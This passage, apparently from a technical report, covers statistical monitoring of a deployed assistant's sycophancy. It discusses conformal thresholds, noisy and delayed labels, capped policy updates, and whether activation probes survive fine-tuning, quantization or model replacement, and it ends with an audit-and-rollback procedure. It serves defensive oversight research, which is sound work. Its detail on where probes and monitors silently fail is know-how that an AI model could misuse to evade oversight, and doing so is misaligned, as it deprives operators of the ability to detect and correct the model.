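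Schirmer and colleagues also tried using the probabilities Mistral assigned to its own tokens, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. They scored each step by its least probable token. With a false-alarm target near 30%, monitors using the process reward model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, and those using token probabilities caught about 50%. Flagging 30% of solutions at random would catch 30% of the wrong ones, so token probabilities were not far above chance. Conformal risk control limits false alarms even when the score is useless, so the operator has to measure detection separately.

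### Updating the threshold during use

An operator who keeps receiving labels can adjust the threshold as conditions change. The basic method comes from conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers and aims for the set to contain the right one at a chosen rate. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the error level used to build each set:

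α(t + 1) = α(t) + γ·[α − err(t)]

Here α is the target error rate, err(t) is 1 if the latest set left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. A lower α(t) gives a wider set. With a target of 10%, each error lowers α(t) by 0.9γ and each success raises it by 0.1γ, so the changes cancel out when one set in ten is wrong.

In the long run this works for any sequence of data, because a low enough α(t) makes the set include every answer, and that set cannot be wrong. After T rounds, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

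[max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ]/(γT)

With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used, and a starting level of 0.1, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 rounds and 1.8 after 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weak for the first weeks of a small service. The method can adapt much faster than the bound guarantees. The adaptive version kept two-year error rates close to the target on four stocks for which a fixed error level had clearly failed, even for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

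This is integral control of an error rate. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) shows that the setting at any time is the starting value plus a multiple of the sum of past deviations from the target. The paper's controller makes the integral term react much more strongly once that sum becomes large, and replaces the derivative term with a second model that forecasts the next error. In forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, the official 80% intervals missed 8 times in 10 weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21. The controller reduced this to 3 misses because its forecasting model had learned from similar mistakes in other states. An operator might likewise use errors in one language to anticipate errors in another.

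For a safety monitor, an error could be an unsafe conversation that passes without an alarm, and the most extreme setting would flag everything. A steering dial may have no setting that reaches the target, so this guarantee covers alarm thresholds but not steering. It also covers only the average error rate over time, so a monitor could meet a 10% target while missing every unsafe conversation in one language.

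### What wrong labels do

Integral action brings the recorded error rate to the target, and the true rate can be different. Suppose the target is 10% and the labels miss a fifth of true errors. The loop settles when 0.8θ = 0.10, where θ is the true error rate, so θ is 12.5%. If the labels instead catch every error but mark 5% of correct cases as errors, the loop settles when

θ + 0.05·(1 − θ) = 0.10

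which gives a true rate of about 5.3%. That is safer than intended, but the operator pays for it with more alarms or wider sets. If the labels marked more than 10% of correct cases as errors, the target would be unreachable.

Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, derived the gap for labels that are replaced by a random class with probability ν:

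gap = ν/(1 − ν) · [(1 − α) − average share of all classes in the set]

With 5% noise, a 10% target and very small sets, the true error rate is again 5.3%, which is 4.7 points below the target. In a test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 15% of the labels were random. Even a small set that always contained the right class would have had a recorded error rate of nearly 15%, so the controller kept widening the sets, to an average of 171 classes. Coverage was 8.4 points away from its 90% target. Subtracting the expected effect of random labels from each update cut that gap to 0.2 points and the average set to 13 classes.

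This correction requires that the noise rate is known and that mistakes are equally likely to fall on any class. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a similar correction for a fixed calibration set and also requires a known noise distribution. Mistakes about sycophancy are probably less uniform, since labellers may miss quiet agreement more often than gushing praise. An operator can estimate the two error rates from a carefully checked subset and apply the misclassification correction, but should repeat the estimate when the mix of cases changes.

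### Late and missing labels

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version of the adaptive rule for labels that arrive τ rounds late. Each new level starts from the level that produced the newly labelled result. With a delay of five rounds, the level for round 6 depends on round 1 and the level for round 7 on round 2, so the rule splits into five sequences. Each sequence receives feedback on its last level before updating again, which avoids the overshoot that late labels otherwise cause. But each gets only a fifth of the updates, so adaptation is slower.

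Late labels become less useful the faster conditions change. El Halabi and Brandt divide the labelling delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. In simulations where errors faded steadily, this ratio explained performance well, but it did so less well for processes with changing volatility or sudden switches. If labels take two weeks and the mix of users changes every few days, the operator would be correcting for conditions that no longer hold.

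Some labels never arrive. If the operator audits each conversation with probability p, multiplying each update by 1/p keeps the updates correct on average, as *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes. At an audit rate of 5%, each update is multiplied by 20, so a step size that worked with full labelling would make the threshold fluctuate sharply.

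Reviewers may also be able to follow only a limited number of pending cases. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, choose at random which cases to follow and weight their labels accordingly. With room for K cases, a longest delay of D rounds and a horizon of T rounds, the main term in their bound on the deviation from the target scales as

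(D/T)^(K/(K + 1))

For D = 100 and T = 10,000, the bound without its constants is 0.1 if the review queue holds one case and 0.02 if it holds five, and it approaches 0.01 as the queue grows. The constants make the actual values larger, but the scaling suggests that a small queue can do nearly as well as one that holds every pending case.

These methods fail if the outcome affects whether or when a label arrives. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves a guarantee for late labels only when the delay is unrelated to whether the system made an error. If reviewers approve harmless conversations within a day but argue for a week about borderline flattery, an operator who acts on the first day's labels will underestimate sycophancy.

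Reviewing only flagged conversations creates a similar problem, because the operator learns about false alarms but never about misses. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) studies a related case, in which the true label appears only when the prediction set contains it. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, go further and assume that the system never learns whether any of its own decisions was right. It can only refer some inputs to a person or a stronger model instead of deciding them itself. Over T inputs, referring a random fraction T^(−1/3) keeps the expected shortfall in coverage to the same order. A million conversations would require 10,000 referrals, with a shortfall on the order of one percentage point. Skalse and colleagues also prove that choosing the referrals adaptively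 cannot improve on a fixed random rate in the worst case.

### When the operator changes the policy

Labels collected under one version of an assistant may not describe the next version. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from an accepted policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it. They cap the ratio between each reply's probability under the new policy and its probability under the safe one:

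capped probability ∝ min(new probability, β · safe probability)

A small β keeps the assistant near the safe policy, and a large β gives the new one.

Suppose the safe policy gives a cautious reply 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time. The new policy gives the bold reply 80% of the time, and a fifth of bold replies are harmful, so the rate of harm would rise from 2% to 16%. With β = 2, the minimum is 0.2 for both replies, so each has a probability of 50% after rescaling and the rate of harm is 10%. The operator can calculate this before deployment by giving each bold reply in the old data a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The method raises β from a small value and stops before the weighted loss, plus an allowance for the next unknown case, exceeds the target. To apply the cap, the system samples from the new policy and rejects some of the replies that are much more likely under it than under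 the safe policy.

The guarantee holds up to a term that depends on how much β would change if one calibration example were different. It assumes that the safe policy's risk is below the target and that the mix of prompts stays the same. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

In one experiment, a language model had to design sequences that satisfied constraints. Without the cap, over 80% of its proposals soon violated the constraints. With the cap, the violation rate followed the chosen target, and moderate targets led to slightly better designs because the model wasted fewer trials.

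A steered language model fits this framework because software can compute a reply's probability with and without steering. Long replies are difficult, though, because the per-token changes multiply. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the new setting, the whole reply is about 17,000 times as likely, and the calibrated cap might then allow hardly any change. The method also relies on the judge's labels for the old replies, so it can't correct errors in those labels.

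### Probes after a model update

A probe reads a model's activations, so changing the model may change what the probe's score means. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this for routine updates to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. Duan trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Duan then used the same probes to score each updated model's activations. The experiment covered 12 kinds of update, six layers and five samples of training data for each probe. Some quantized versions of Gemma were unavailable, so Duan ran 2,520 of the 2,880 planned tests.

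Quantization stores a model's numbers with less precision so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its existing weights, and QLoRA does the same on a quantized model. In the table, a drop in AUC of at least 0.05 is large, and an AUC below 0.70 is a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
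| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Across all the quantized models, 1.9% of cells had a large drop. Over all updates, the share of cells with a large drop varied by probe, from 57% for the personal information probe to 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals. The refusal probe stayed comparatively stable after fine-tuning on refusals, so an operator can't assume that the probe most closely related to the training will degrade most.

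A small drop in AUC can hide a larger drop in detection at a strict threshold. For the high-stakes probe, median AUC fell by only 0.014, but the share of true cases caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points.

The information was usually still in the activations. In 42 cells, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also tried a repair that needs no new labels, which was to run the same prompts through the old and new models, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the original probe to the mapped activations. In a separate grid of 216 cells, 105 did not need repair, and the map repaired the other 111. Maps fitted to mismatched prompts failed.

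Duan used a lenient standard, counting a cell as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUC or rose above 0.70. Typical results exceeded this standard. For personal information, the best repaired AUC was between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

The study gives less assurance about a behaviour like sycophancy, because its main probes classified prompts, whose correct labels stay the same when the model changes. Sycophancy is a property of the replies, which an update may change. In a smaller test of 12 cells, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes that read responses and by 0.030 for probes that read prompts. AUC also doesn't measure offsets in probe scores, so the setpoint and alarm threshold still need recalibrating after a successful repair.

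An operator with many probes can decide which to check first. Duan trained a model to predict how much AUC would fall after an update, using only information available beforehand. When the operator could recheck only 30% of cells, the model's ranking identified up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than a simpler method based on past averages.

### Moving a probe to another model

Replacing the whole model is harder to handle because the new model's activations may have a different number of dimensions. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its angular distances to a fixed set of 300 to 600 examples, called anchors. Every model can process the same anchors, so a probe trained on these distances in one model can run on another without new labels.

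On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' AUROC above chance. A transferred probe predicted whether a mathematics solution would be correct with an AUROC of 0.780, about the same as a conventional probe trained on the target model (0.779). On BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864. Losses were larger in the share of cases caught at a 10% false-alarm rate. The anchored probes lost less performance than conventional probes when a model was fine-tuned or quantized.

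Transfer sometimes failed. On GPT-OSS 20B, the transferred mathematics probe scored 0.524, barely above chance, although a probe trained directly on that model reached about 0.785. An operator without labels from the new model could not have detected this failure. Transfer therefore gives a starting point for recalibration, but operators still need labels from the new model before a controller can rely on the signal.

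### An operating procedure

The operator should decide in advance which events call for recalibration, since the proxy signal may look normal after any of them.

| Event | Before the controller relies on the signal again |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning or a new model | Realign or retrain probes, refit b and c with new labels, and remeasure g, including its sign |
| Quantization | Check the probe and alarm threshold on a small labelled sample |
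| New system prompt or examples | Check the offset b |
| New judge model or rubric | Rescore stored conversations that already have trusted labels |
| New language, product or user group | Collect labels from that group and test whether it needs its own threshold |
| Dial outside its calibrated range | Label conversations at the new setting |

Changes in users and topics may have no obvious starting date, so the operator also needs regular audits from the measurement kept out of the loop. Suppose the target is for 10% of conversations to be sycophantic, and the operator wants to detect a rise to 15%. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detecting the rise, the sample size is

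n = [1.645·√(0.10 × 0.90) + 1.282·√(0.15 × 0.85)]² / 0.05² ≈ 360

The two multipliers come from the normal distribution. The operator draws 360 conversations at random, including some that raised no alarm, and the audit fails if 46 or more are sycophantic. Weekly audits would produce two or three false alarms a year. Detecting the same rise separately in five languages would take 360 labels for each language.

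This calculation assumes the labels are correct. If auditors miss a fifth of sycophantic conversations, a true rate of 15% is measured as 12%, and the audit would detect it only about a third of the time. The operator should therefore adjust the limit of 46 for known labelling errors.

The operator should freeze the controller after a failed audit or an unchecked model update, when labels stop arriving, or when the dial stays at its limit for many batches. Freezing means holding the dial where it is and pausing the integral term to avoid windup. This prevents a faulty signal from moving the behaviour further, but it also leaves new disturbances uncorrected, so audits should be more frequent during a freeze.

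If the audit shows that the current setting is unacceptable, the operator needs to restore the last configuration that passed an audit, not just freeze the current one. That means restoring the model, system prompt, dial setting, probe and thresholds together. Restoring only the dial could make matters worse, because −3 may have a different effect on the new model than on the old one. If a security flaw rules out the old model, the operator can raise the alarm threshold and send more conversations to human reviewers, or restrict the service to what those reviewers can handle.

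After recalibration, the controller should restart with a low gain. At a loop gain of 0.2, about 11% of an initial deviation remains after ten batches, so the next audit can reasonably take place then. The operator should keep the previous configuration ready until the controller passes that audit.
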